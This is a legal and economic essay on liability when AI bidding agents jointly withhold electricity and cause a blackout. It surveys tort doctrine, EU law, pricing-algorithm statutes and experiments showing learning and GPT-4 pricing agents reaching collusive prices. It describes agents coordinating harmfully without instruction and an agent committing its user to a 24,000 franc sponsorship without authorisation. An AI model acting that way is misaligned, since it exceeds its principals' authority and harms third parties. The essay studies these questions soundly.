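Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, report the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed only by people and the other using an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. As summarised, the example is odd because two equal discharges must each have been either necessary to cross the threshold or sufficient alone. If both were necessary, the ordinary but-for test already works. The three batteries fit the rule better, since no single fleet's withholding was necessary or sufficient for the blackout.

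The rule is less certain if the defendant was careless but the other two operators were careful. In a similar case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had inhaled silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust it should have prevented had contributed materially to his illness. A court might treat a blackout differently, because it happens all at once when supply falls too low, whereas the judges treated the illness as the gradual result of all the dust.

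Mishcon de Reya's description doesn't settle how much each defendant must pay. When a court can't divide a harm, English law usually imposes joint and several liability, so one careless operator might have to pay for all of it, at least at first. Supporters of the third view can accept this, since the operator's own fault still decides *whether* it is liable, but accepting it brings them closer to the fourth view than they may want. The result would differ if the network company had cut off districts in turn instead of losing the whole town. An extra 20 megawatts would then have kept the power on in some districts, and each operator would be a but-for cause of part of the loss.

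Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) distinguishes material contribution from the rule in *Fairchild*, a 2002 case about workers who had been exposed to asbestos by several employers. Scientists couldn't show whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the House of Lords held that an employer could be liable for materially increasing the risk. That rule would suit the Swiss case of the two boulders, where nobody knew which man's boulder had killed the fisherman. It helps little with the batteries, because a court could know exactly what each fleet did and the but-for test would still fail. So far, courts have applied the rule only to personal injury.

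The but-for test may give a different result if the court also considers the several months before that evening, when the agents were learning from one another's bids. If this operator's agent had followed the reserve rule throughout, prices on tight evenings might have stayed lower, and its rivals' agents might never have learned that waiting was profitable. The operator would then be a but-for cause. The taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or guardrails, and an expert with copies of all three agents could replay those months with the rule in place. If a company had failed to keep the necessary records, the court could draw inferences against it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore advises lawyers to think early about preserving audit logs and testing documents.

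The operator may also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. The taskforce mostly rejects this argument, except where acts of that kind were unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expresses more doubt about suing users, since an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, but it accepts that a user can foresee the steps a task normally requires. Waiting for a better price is such a step for a battery agent. Blycha and colleagues go further and argue that an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk a company should foresee.

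### Damage

Even a careless operator that caused the blackout might not owe the town £9 million. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors negligently cut the power cable to a metal factory in Birmingham. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on it. It got nothing for four more batches it could have processed if the power had stayed on, because English negligence law generally compensates financial loss only when it results from injury or property damage.

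Most of a town's losses in a blackout are probably of that kind. A butcher could claim for spoiled meat, but a cinema that had to close for the night couldn't claim for lost ticket sales. The patient's family has a much better claim, since the law of negligence protects life and health more fully than profits.

### What the taskforce left open

A&O Shearman report an important qualification to the taskforce's confidence. It acknowledges that multi-agent systems, and agents with a high degree of autonomy, can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways. At higher levels of autonomy, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable unless they develop the existing law of tort. That is hard to square with the claim that existing law is enough, unless "existing law" includes whatever judges may later add to it. (In a common law system it partly does, but that is little comfort to a company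 that wants to know its position now.)

The waste plants example doesn't fill this gap, because the plants' discharges add up in the river but neither plant responds to the other. In the learned version of the blackout, each agent's behaviour partly depends on what the other two do, so the court has to decide how much of a rival's behaviour a careful company should have expected its own agent to provoke. Blycha and colleagues list a related unresolved question: what happens when agents from different organisations cooperate towards a shared goal by unlawful means such as price-fixing.

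### Autonomy as a defence

Under California's AB 316, as *Acting with AI* explains, nobody who built, altered or used an AI system can defeat a claim merely by arguing that the system acted on its own. The statute still allows arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A Californian operator therefore couldn't escape liability by saying that its agent chose to withhold, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen that choice, or that the town would have lost power anyway.

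AB 316 doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and a user. *Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford, proposes that courts use the record of the user's interaction with the agent to find the step at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised. The division of responsibility then depends on how the user and the agent were working together at that step.

- If the user controlled every step, the AI was only a tool, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
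- If the user set a goal and the agent chose the means, the agent resembles an independent contractor. The user is generally not liable for means that they neither controlled nor approved, and responsibility tends to fall on whoever gave the agent its powers without adequate limits.
- If the agent gave advice and the user acted on it, the user should have checked it, as a lawyer should check a consultant's work. Responsibility moves to the developer if the system hid how uncertain the advice was.
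- If the agent dropped the user's goal and pursued another, the user isn't responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Yao treats this as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. The main question is whether the system gave the man a real chance to approve the payment first. Yao would require developers to build in an approval step before any high-risk act, including those that affect third parties, and to keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

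The proposal is probably too lenient on operators in the battery case. An operator tells its agent to earn as much as it can, and the agent withholds power to do so. The operator then looks like the client of an independent contractor, although it is a professional trader that can check the results daily and keeps the profits. Yao does allow for more blame if a user knowingly gave an agent wide powers or ignored warning signs, and a court would have to rely heavily on that exception here.

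The larger difficulty is that Yao's method follows one user and one agent, and in the learned version, none of the three records may contain a step where an agent went wrong. The proposed check would still be useful. If each agent had to ask a person before withholding power during a declared shortage, at least one of those people might have refused, and a court would know who had approved.

### When one party answers for another's act

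Tort law sometimes holds defendants liable for more than their own carelessness. *Acting with AI* describes three situations in which the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, makes a person liable for harm from another's wrong. The person may have acted with the other under a common design, knowingly given substantial help or encouragement to the other's breach of duty, or substantially helped to bring about the harmful result while breaching a duty of their own.

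Street racing is the usual example of a common design. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two teenagers sped along a Delaware road until one lost control and hit another car. The other teenager stopped in his own lane without touching anyone. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld a verdict against both, because everyone who joins a race on a public road is liable for the injuries it causes, whichever car does the damage. The drivers don't need an explicit agreement to be liable. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, both drivers are liable when one speeds up to stop the other from overtaking, they race side by side for a mile, and one of them hits a third car.

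That race arises in much the same way as the learned version of the blackout, with each side reacting to the other, and it is the town's best precedent for treating the operators as a group. But each driver knows that he is racing and that it is dangerous, and he could end the race by slowing down. Two drivers who both happen to be speeding aren't racing. The operators may not have known that their agents were responding to each other. An operator that noticed the pattern, realised that it put the town's supply at risk and kept its agent running would be much closer to the driver who refuses to be overtaken.

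*Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) shows how far liability can extend once a court finds a shared enterprise. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed a doctor who surprised him during a break-in in Washington, DC. Linda Hamilton, who lived with him, wasn't there and hadn't planned any killing, but for years she had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his sales of stolen goods. The federal appeals court inferred from this that she had agreed to take part in an illegal business, and held her liable for the killing as a foreseeable result of it. This resembles the extended form of joint criminal enterprise under which Tadić was convicted, though Hamilton only had to pay damages.

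The court also held Hamilton liable for aiding Welch, which doesn't require an agreement. It does require that Welch committed a wrong, and that Hamilton was generally aware she was playing a part in something illegal and knowingly gave substantial help. The court considered, among other things, how much she had helped and for how long, her relationship with Welch, and her state of mind.

The US Supreme Court applied this test to technology companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms and hadn't done enough to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding someone means consciously and culpably taking part in their wrongdoing to help it succeed, and that the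 companies had treated the group like any other user. Their recommendation algorithms matched content to users in the same way, whatever the content was.

A developer that sells the same bidding agent to all three fleets has a good defence under *Taamneh*, even if it knows generally that some customers' agents withhold power. Its defence would be much weaker if it had tuned the agents to withhold together. The three operators are even harder to describe as helpers, since none of them did anything for the others except stay out of the market.

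English law is stricter still. A party that knowingly makes a wrong easier isn't liable unless it helps bring the wrong about under a common design with the wrongdoer. In 1988, for instance, the House of Lords held that Amstrad wasn't liable for selling twin-deck cassette machines that it knew many buyers would use to copy music illegally. The help must also be more than trivial. In *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish* (2015), activists from an American conservation group had attacked a fish farm's cages in the Mediterranean and released the bluefin tuna. The owner sued the group's British charity, which had raised £1,730 for the campaign through a mailshot and recruited two volunteers. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the charity by three votes to two because it had contributed so little.

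All of these rules also assume that somebody committed a wrong for the others to share. If each fleet could lawfully wait until seven o'clock, the town can't hold them liable by showing that they helped one another to wait. Only the last of the Restatement's rules, which covers people who breach a duty of their own, applies without a shared design or knowing help, and under that rule the claimants must still prove that each operator was careless.

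### When everyone took reasonable care

Now suppose that the developers tested their agents against simulated rivals and found nothing alarming. The operators read the test reports and checked the results each week, and the market had never come close to a shortage. All three agents still withhold supply, the town loses power and the patient dies. None of the companies has to pay damages, because none breached its duty.

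Supporters of the third view accept this result. Some losses are nobody's fault, and in those cases "the risk of harm lies where it falls", in the taskforce's words, quoted by Freshfields. Strict liability for defective products is an exception, but in English law it is unlikely to cover AI supplied purely as software. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended the same principle in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that courts are expensive and that the state shouldn't use them to move a loss from one person to another without a good reason, such as the defendant's carelessness. Merely having caused the loss isn't enough. People who want protection from accidents can buy insurance.

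Their better argument is that the gap shrinks with experience. After the first blackout, every developer and operator knows that bidding agents can all withhold at once, and any that ignores the danger is careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* similarly predicts that users of AI agents will face more liability for negligence as the dangers become common knowledge. By this argument, each kind of disaster should happen only once or twice without anyone being at fault.

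This argument is persuasive for a danger that stays the same, but agents change. A developer that fixes the withholding problem may release an agent that finds some other profitable pattern, and its first victims will again have nobody to sue. The comparison with an ordinary accident, such as a lightning strike, is also imperfect because the operators may have profited from the blackout. They were waiting for a higher price, and if the shortage raised the price, they earned more on any power they sold afterwards. A regulator could take that profit away without proving carelessness if the market's rules allowed it, but the money wouldn't necessarily go to the people who lost power.

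Judging companies one at a time can also make a badly run system look blameless. An operator can't test its agent against rivals' agents it has no access to, so it may reasonably not know how they will behave together. The market platform sees every bid and could impose a reserve rule on all three fleets, so it is the most natural place to look for fault. But the claimants would have to show that the platform owed them a duty to prevent harm by other companies, and English courts are as reluctant to impose that duty as they are to make a battery owner sell.

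## The case for joint liability without a common plan

Under the third view, the patient's family gets nothing if every company took reasonable care. Supporters of the fourth view reject that result. They wouldn't require proof of an agreement, and mostly wouldn't require proof of carelessness either. A company would be liable because its agent was connected to the others, or because the company benefited from what the agents did or had some control over them. In the strictest form of this view, the companies would be jointly and severally liable.

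The argument rests on who chose the risk. The operators decided to put agents into a market full of other companies' agents. They keep the profits and can agree by contract who bears the losses. The patient could neither choose the risk nor negotiate who would bear the losses. As Blycha and colleagues note, a contract between companies may not cover harm that their agents' collective behaviour causes to a stranger, who then has to rely on the general law. The UK taskforce left open how such contracts fit with negligence when several agents are involved, and Blycha and colleagues regard this as the most significant legal question that their scheme leaves for later.

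### Five proposals

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, considers products whose parts come from several companies. Suppose a burglar alarm fails. One company made the alarm, another made the smart-home hub it plugs into, a third installed it and a fourth runs the underlying software. The owner can show that the system failed, but not which part of it. The group would treat the four companies as a "commercial and technological unit". Each would owe the owner the whole loss unless it could show that its own part didn't cause the failure. To decide whether companies form a unit, a court would consider whether they marketed their parts together, how far the parts depend on one another, and how specific the combination is.

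In the blackout, one operator's agent and the forecasting service that feeds it might form such a unit. The three operators wouldn't form one together, because they are rivals with no contract and their agents only bid in the same market. The shared-forecast version would probably contain three units, with the forecaster in each. The proposal also requires proof that at least one part of the unit caused the damage in a way that creates liability, so it helps a victim who can't tell which company is liable but doesn't create liability where there was none.

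In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, Beckers and Teubner (2021) propose a separate regime for interconnected algorithms, which they call crowds. They would apply vicarious liability to a single autonomous agent. They treat a crowd, however, as a pool of risk and would compensate its victims from a collective fund, so nobody would have to find the agent that did the damage. This suits the learned version well. But the members of the pool never agreed to join it, so a legislature or regulator has to decide who belongs.

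The choice of which companies to include in the pool can greatly change what each one pays. Suppose companies contribute to the £9 million loss in proportion to the power they could have supplied. If the pool contains only the three battery fleets, each pays £3 million. If it contains every supplier in the market, each fleet pays about £2.1 million, and the suppliers of the other 50 megawatts pay about £2.6 million in total, even though they sold all their available power that evening.

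Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, give the example of a self-learning drone that swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft and crashes onto someone below. The drone did what its maker intended, and its operator couldn't influence the manoeuvre, so the injured person may have nobody to sue. They argue that the crash differs from a lightning strike because people chose to fly the drone and expected to benefit from it. Their proposal focuses on control, and would make everyone who designs, deploys or uses such a technology liable unless they could prove that they had no control at all.

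However, each would pay only in proportion to its control. Custers and colleagues expressly reject joint and several liability, so the victim would bear the share of any company that went bankrupt. They would also recognise partial duties, such as a duty to report a risk without a duty to fix it. An operator that noticed all three fleets withholding might have to warn the market even though it couldn't control its rivals. They concede that shares are hard to set when a system behaves in ways nobody could have predicted, which seriously limits their approach in the learned version.

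The platform where agents meet is at least easy to identify. *Operational Agency* briefly proposes that a platform operator's choice to let agents interact without moderation is a decision about safety. A court could ask whether the operator made that decision carefully, as it could with a developer who leaves out a content filter. If courts accepted such a duty, the town could sue the electricity market for failing to impose a reserve rule. But the scheme is "not a strict liability regime", and it divides damages by comparative fault, so a careful platform would pay nothing. Some agents also interact without a platform. Reid and colleagues describe open environments, where agents deal with one another over public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

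*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), compares a group of agents to a firm. When employees together cause harm, corporate law makes the firm liable as a single entity, and the paper suggests a similar arrangement for groups of agents. The comparison is imperfect because a firm has its own assets and people who chose to work for it, whereas the three battery agents own nothing and never joined anything.

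Their paper proposes a partial answer, that agents post a bond before they take on high-stakes tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. In the learned version, the overseer might find neither malice nor negligence.

Only the fund and the control-based rule would clearly compensate the family in the learned version if every company had been careful.

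| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays | Basis for the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and technological unit | Part of a jointly supplied product caused the harm, but the victim can't tell which part | Any member of the unit, for the whole loss | Members divide the loss afterwards |
| Collective fund | Harm from interconnected algorithms | A fund that the industry pays for | The fund's rules, for example market share |
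| Overlapping liability | Some control over the technology | Everyone who can't prove that they had none | Degree of control |
| Platform liability | A careless decision to let agents interact freely | The platform operator, alongside any other careless party | Comparative fault |
| The collective as a firm | Harm from the agents' collective actions | The collective, with bonds or insurance behind it | Left open |

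### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU law already allows companies that make or supply defective products to be held jointly liable without a common plan. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates those rules for products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. Companies liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable, and national law governs what they can recover from one another. The claimant does not have to prove fault but must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

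Software now counts as a product, so the developer of a battery agent may be liable. The provider of a forecasting service may be liable too, if the developer built the service into the agent and a flaw in the forecasts made the agent defective. An operator becomes liable as a manufacturer if it develops its own agent, or if it substantially modifies someone else's without the manufacturer's consent and then uses it. Merely running an agent doesn't make an operator liable.

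Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use together with it. So a developer can't simply answer that its agent was safe on its own. But it isn't clear that anyone uses a rival's agent in the same market "together with" the developer's, in the way that they use the burglar alarm with its hub.

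Claimants get considerable help with evidence. Once they have made a plausible case, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it has, and the court will presume a defect if it doesn't. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can rebut either presumption. These rules would help a family that can't examine how an agent works. They would help less in the learned version, where complete records might show three agents doing roughly what their developers designed them to do.

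The manufacturer of the lift in Matthias's example would find it harder to avoid liability by arguing that the lift had changed its own settings after installation. A manufacturer that can still update a product's software generally can't defend itself by showing that the software defect appeared after the sale. But it has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

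The directive's biggest limit is the range of losses it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. If the blackout happened in the EU, the patient's family and a household whose freezer thawed could claim. The town couldn't, because it isn't a natural person. The directive doesn't cover the cinema's lost ticket sales, which are a purely financial loss. Even the butcher, who could claim for spoiled meat in English negligence law, would get nothing under the directive, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. National law can still cover these losses on other grounds, such as fault. EU countries may also set up compensation schemes for injured people who can't recover because nobody is liable or the liable companies are insolvent. These schemes come fairly close to the fund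 Beckers and Teubner want, but they are limited to damage from defective products.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. Custers and colleagues cite the proposal as a sign that the EU was moving toward their position. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally did so that October. A claim that an operator was careless therefore depends on each country's law.

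### When nobody knows who caused the harm

American courts have sometimes made defendants pay without proof of which one did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail at the same moment, in the direction of a third man. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one of them could prove that he hadn't caused it. The Swiss boulder case raised the same problem, but the two men in it faced criminal punishment.

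The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a synthetic hormone that her mother had taken during pregnancy. Some 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't find out which one had made the pills her mother took. The court let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay her damages in proportion to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills. In 1988 the court clarified that this liability isn't joint.

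The earlier case of *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972) may suit the batteries better. Blasting caps had injured children, and nobody could identify which companies had made them. A handful of companies made nearly all the caps in the United States, and according to the complaint they had cooperated on safety and labelling through a trade association. A federal judge in New York held that they could be jointly liable if they had jointly controlled the risk. He warned against applying this to industries with many companies, and the *Sindell* court declined to apply it to the makers of DES. Three battery operators are few enough, and they might jointly control the risk if an industry body wrote the safety rules for all their agents.

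These cases are only partial precedents for the fourth view. Like the English rule in *Fairchild*, they help a victim who can't tell which defendant caused the harm, but the town has a different problem. Also, both hunters had been careless, and the drug makers had allegedly all sold the same dangerous product. If each fleet may lawfully wait until seven o'clock, none of these cases makes waiting wrongful. The cases would be more useful if, for example, one of several forecasting services had sent out a faulty forecast and nobody could find out which.

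### Laws on pricing software

Legislators have also made it easier to hold companies liable for coordinating through software. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms, including output. The statute prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was probably already illegal. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommendations, and a plaintiff who proves this coercion doesn't have to prove an agreement among competitors.

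AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law, because a complaint now only has to make an agreement plausible and doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The plaintiff must still prove the agreement at trial, so the main effect is that more plaintiffs will get to see the defendants' documents.

New York's rent law, in force since December 2025, removes the need to prove that landlords had an understanding with one another, but only for housing. It applies to software that collects information such as rents or vacancies from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations is treated as having made an unlawful agreement not to compete.

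A similar law for electricity would cover the shared-forecast version of the blackout, where the service pools the operators' private data. It probably wouldn't cover the learned version, because each agent only watched the market. AB 325 probably wouldn't cover that version either, because nobody coerced the operators.

Harrington's proposal in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) could reach some of these cases. He argues that firms collude when their strategies reward a rival for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them. Courts have looked for communication between people because they can't see a strategy inside a manager's head, but they can examine an algorithm by reading its code or testing it on invented data. Harrington would therefore prohibit algorithms with certain properties. Researchers would first run simulations to find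 which properties produce high prices and whether a ban would also block useful pricing.

To apply this to a battery agent, an investigator could simulate an evening on which a rival sells early. If the agent responded by flooding the market at a loss until the rival went back to waiting, it would be punishing the rival, which the law could prohibit. If it kept waiting for the seven o'clock price, it would pass the test, even if all three fleets then left the town without power. This proposal is less collective than the others because each operator would answer only for the algorithm it runs.

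### Who would pay to prevent the blackout

Supporters of joint liability often claim that it would make companies more careful as well as compensating victims. This is much less certain.

Suppose the third fleet sells as usual and the other two withhold, and the town loses £9 million. Either of those two operators could have prevented this at a cost of £5 million, which includes a better agent and the profits it would give up by selling early. One of them should clearly spend the money, since £5 million would save £9 million. But if the law divides the loss equally, each operator expects to pay only £4.5 million. The table shows the first operator's costs.

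| | Second operator prevents the blackout | Second operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First operator spends £5 million | £5 million | £5 million |
| First operator does nothing | £0 | £4.5 million |

Doing nothing is cheaper for the first operator whatever the second one does. The second operator faces the same choice, so neither acts and the town loses power. If the law made one of them liable for the whole £9 million, that operator would spend £5 million to avoid it.

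The problem gets worse as more companies share the loss. When two companies split it equally, neither has a reason to spend more than £4.5 million on prevention. If all nine companies that might be behind the three agents split it equally, none has a reason to spend more than £1 million. Companies will still take cheap precautions, but they may not take expensive ones, even when those are worth the cost.

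Joint and several liability hardly changes this if both operators can pay. Whichever operator pays the town can recover £4.5 million from the other, so each ends up paying the same as before. Abolishing the right to recover a share, as American antitrust law does, doesn't help much either, because an operator that thinks it has an even chance of being the one the town sues still expects to pay £4.5 million on average.

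Joint liability matters when one operator is bankrupt, because the other still owes the town the full £9 million. That prospect can also make the solvent operator more careful. If it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of being unable to pay, its expected bill rises above £5 million and prevention becomes cheaper. An operator close to bankruptcy has little reason to be careful under either rule.

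The two operators could instead agree to spend £2.5 million each, which would leave both better off. But rivals who discuss when to sell their power take a separate legal risk, even if they intend to sell more of it.

All this favours putting the loss on one party, ideally whichever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The international conventions on nuclear accidents similarly make the plant's operator liable. In aviation, a passenger can claim from the airline, which can then sue whoever was at fault. Custers and colleagues note that airlines rarely do so, because it is expensive and can upset valuable contracts. If companies behind AI agents behaved the same way, joint liability would leave the whole loss with whichever company the victim sued. That would probably be the richest company, which may not be the one best able to prevent the next blackout.

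In the battery case, the best defendant is probably the market platform, because it can impose the reserve rule on every fleet. The platform proposal in *Operational Agency* therefore targets the right one, but its division of damages by fault could bring back the problem of small shares.

### The cost to careful companies

Suppose one operator follows the reserve rule but its two rivals withhold everything, so the town still loses power. If liability depends only on being connected to the other agents, the careful operator owes £3 million, the same as each rival, and if both rivals go bankrupt, it owes the full £9 million.

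Supporters can reply that the companies' final shares should depend on fault, so that the careful operator gets its money back from the careless ones. This doesn't work if the careless ones are bankrupt, which is when joint liability matters most. Either the victim or the careful operator then has to bear the loss, though neither did anything wrong. I think it should be the operator when a patient has died, since it profits from the market and can buy insurance.

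The argument is weaker for a cinema's lost ticket sales. As a compromise, many American states hold a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault exceeds some threshold, often 50%.

Joint liability could also discourage companies from working together. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would look for joint marketing and technical interdependence, so a company could reduce its exposure by keeping its system closed. Custers and colleagues accept that their own proposal might lead companies to avoid close cooperation, or even to avoid learning how a technology works so they can deny having any control over it. Two battery operators that shared warnings about coming shortages might look more like a unit than two whose agents had silently learned to withhold. A rule that covers everyone in the market, as a fund could, avoids this problem because a company gains nothing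 by cutting its ties with the others.

*Operational Agency* answers a similar worry by arguing that legal uncertainty deters innovation more than clear standards do. This argument works well for a fault-based rule, under which a company knows what it has to do to avoid liability, but poorly for a rule under which a company can do everything right and still have to pay for harm its rivals caused.

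Insurance is the usual answer to that complaint, but insurers already struggle to price the risks of AI because they can't easily estimate how often a system will fail or how much damage it will do. *Operational Agency* expects this to improve as developers document their safety measures, much as cyber insurers came to ask about specific security controls. Under joint liability, though, the insurer of one fleet would also cover the behaviour of two others that it may have no right to inspect. A single blackout could also lead to claims on all three policies.

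Tomašev and colleagues would make insurance a condition of entering a market for agents, with premiums based on how risky an agent's tasks are. If one insurer covered all three fleets, it could examine the agents together and charge more to any operator that refused a reserve rule. The insurer would then hold private data from three competitors and influence how much power each of them sold. Competition authorities would ask how this arrangement differs from the forecasting service, even if the insurer was pressing the operators to sell more.

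## Whether agents coordinate when nobody planned it

The learned version of the blackout assumes that three agents can come to withhold power without any person or machine proposing it. Researchers have tested assumptions like this for years, mostly with software that sets prices. Accounts of their results often fail to separate three claims: that agents reached a joint outcome that harmed somebody else, that they communicated an agreement to each other, and that some person intended the outcome or the agreement. The evidence that agents reach harmful joint outcomes is now fairly good. The evidence that they communicate agreements is narrower, and experiments rarely test what any person intended.

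### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published the experiment that most later work builds on. They had simple pricing programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each program received the previous round's prices and its own profit, and the only signal it could send its rival was its price. Nobody had programmed them to match or threaten each other.

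The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table that scores every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is the set of prices from the last round. The score estimates all the profit that will follow, now and later, from charging that price. After each round the program corrects the score it has just used:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

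Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives later profit. This rule can lead to high prices in four steps.

1. At first the program picks many prices at random, which fills in the table.
2. Undercutting the rival wins customers, so the score for a price cut rises.
3. The rival is learning too, and its best reply to a cut turns out to be a cut of its own. The first program then earns less in the following rounds, and the δ term carries that loss back into the score for cutting.
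4. Once the score for cutting drops below the score for staying put, both programs keep their prices high.

The trained programs punish price cuts. If one cuts its price, the other follows it down, and both climb back over several rounds. Some arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose two petrol stations each earn £100 a day at the high price. A station that undercuts earns £160 that day, but then both earn £40 a day in a price war. The cut gains £60 once and loses £60 on every later day, so it pays only if the station values each day's profit at less than half the previous day's. (The programs' price wars eventually end, so the programs need to be somewhat more patient than this.)

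So the programs reached a harmful outcome that nobody designed them to reach, with no agreement beyond the prices themselves. Critics doubted that this would happen outside a laboratory. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists the main objections, which are that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. The 2020 programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, so a program that changed its price every five minutes would take years to train. They also stop colluding when they meet a new rival, as *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) notes. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, adds that price signals are a poor substitute for conversation when firms differ and would want different agreements.

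The best-known field study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, examined German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. The researchers had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. According to the summary in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), margins (the gap between price and cost) rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. If the software had simply made each station better at pricing, a lone adopter's margins should have risen too, so the result is good evidence that the programs affected one another. It can't show how, because the researchers couldn't look inside the software or find out what the owners had said to each other.

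### High prices without threats

Harrington's proposed ban on programs that punish price cuts would be enough only if high prices always depended on punishment. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) introduced general readers to research that casts doubt on this. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that two sellers can end up with high prices even if neither seller's program contains a threat.

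In their model, one seller moves first and installs a *no-regret* algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best fixed price would have earned in hindsight. Many standard learning algorithms have this property. The other seller then chooses a pricing method, which can be as simple as drawing prices at random from a fixed distribution, whatever the first seller does.

A seller can raise a rival's prices even while ignoring what the rival charges. Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, and customers will pay up to £1 for it and buy from whichever seller is cheaper. The second seller uses a fixed mix of prices, whatever the first charges. It never charges less than 37p, charges more than 50p about 74% of the time, and charges exactly £1 about 37% of the time. If the first seller charges 50p, it wins 74% of customers and averages 37p per customer, counting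 those it loses. If it charges 99p, it wins only 37% of them but still averages about 37p. The second seller can set the rest of the mix so that every price in between earns the first seller about the same, then adjust it slightly so that 99p earns the most. The first seller's algorithm then learns to charge 99p. The second seller undercuts it most of the time and also averages about 37p. Customers pay 74p on average, although competition should have pushed the price close to zero.

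Both sellers do well from this, so neither has much reason to change. The result holds for any no-regret algorithm and for any second seller that earns at least what random pricing would earn. The proofs guarantee only a price that is a small fraction of the monopoly price, but the numerical evidence puts the price at no less than 74% of the monopoly price, as in the example.

The model is highly simplified, with only two sellers and customers who buy the same amount whatever the price. High prices also depend on the order of moves. In the simplest version, prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use a particular type of common no-regret algorithm. High prices therefore require one seller to optimise against a program that its rival keeps in place, and the person who set up the optimising program may know exactly what they are doing. The theorem shows that high prices don't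 require an agreement, but it doesn't rule out that someone intended them.

### Language models as sellers

The objection about training time mostly doesn't apply to large language models, the technology behind most current AI agents. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out, these models have already learned from broad datasets and can start work in a new market from instructions in ordinary language.

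Fish and colleagues therefore repeated the 2020 experiment with two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each agent set a price 300 times. It saw its own costs, sales and profits, both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. It couldn't send messages, and nobody told it that its rival was a program. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. The researchers repeated that goal in the instructions for 21 runs, and in 21 others they mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more.

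Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds under both sets of instructions. The wording that stressed profit led to much higher prices, and to profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would have made. Some prices went above the monopoly level, which a well-run cartel would have avoided.

The agents also wrote out their plans, so Fish and colleagues could test whether the plans affected prices. They rewound the market to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the market continue. Prices were substantially higher. Concern about price wars can't fully explain the agents' pricing, though, since only 239 of roughly 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned them. The agents also tended to answer a price cut with a cut of their own, and the effect faded over several rounds, much as it had with Q-learning.

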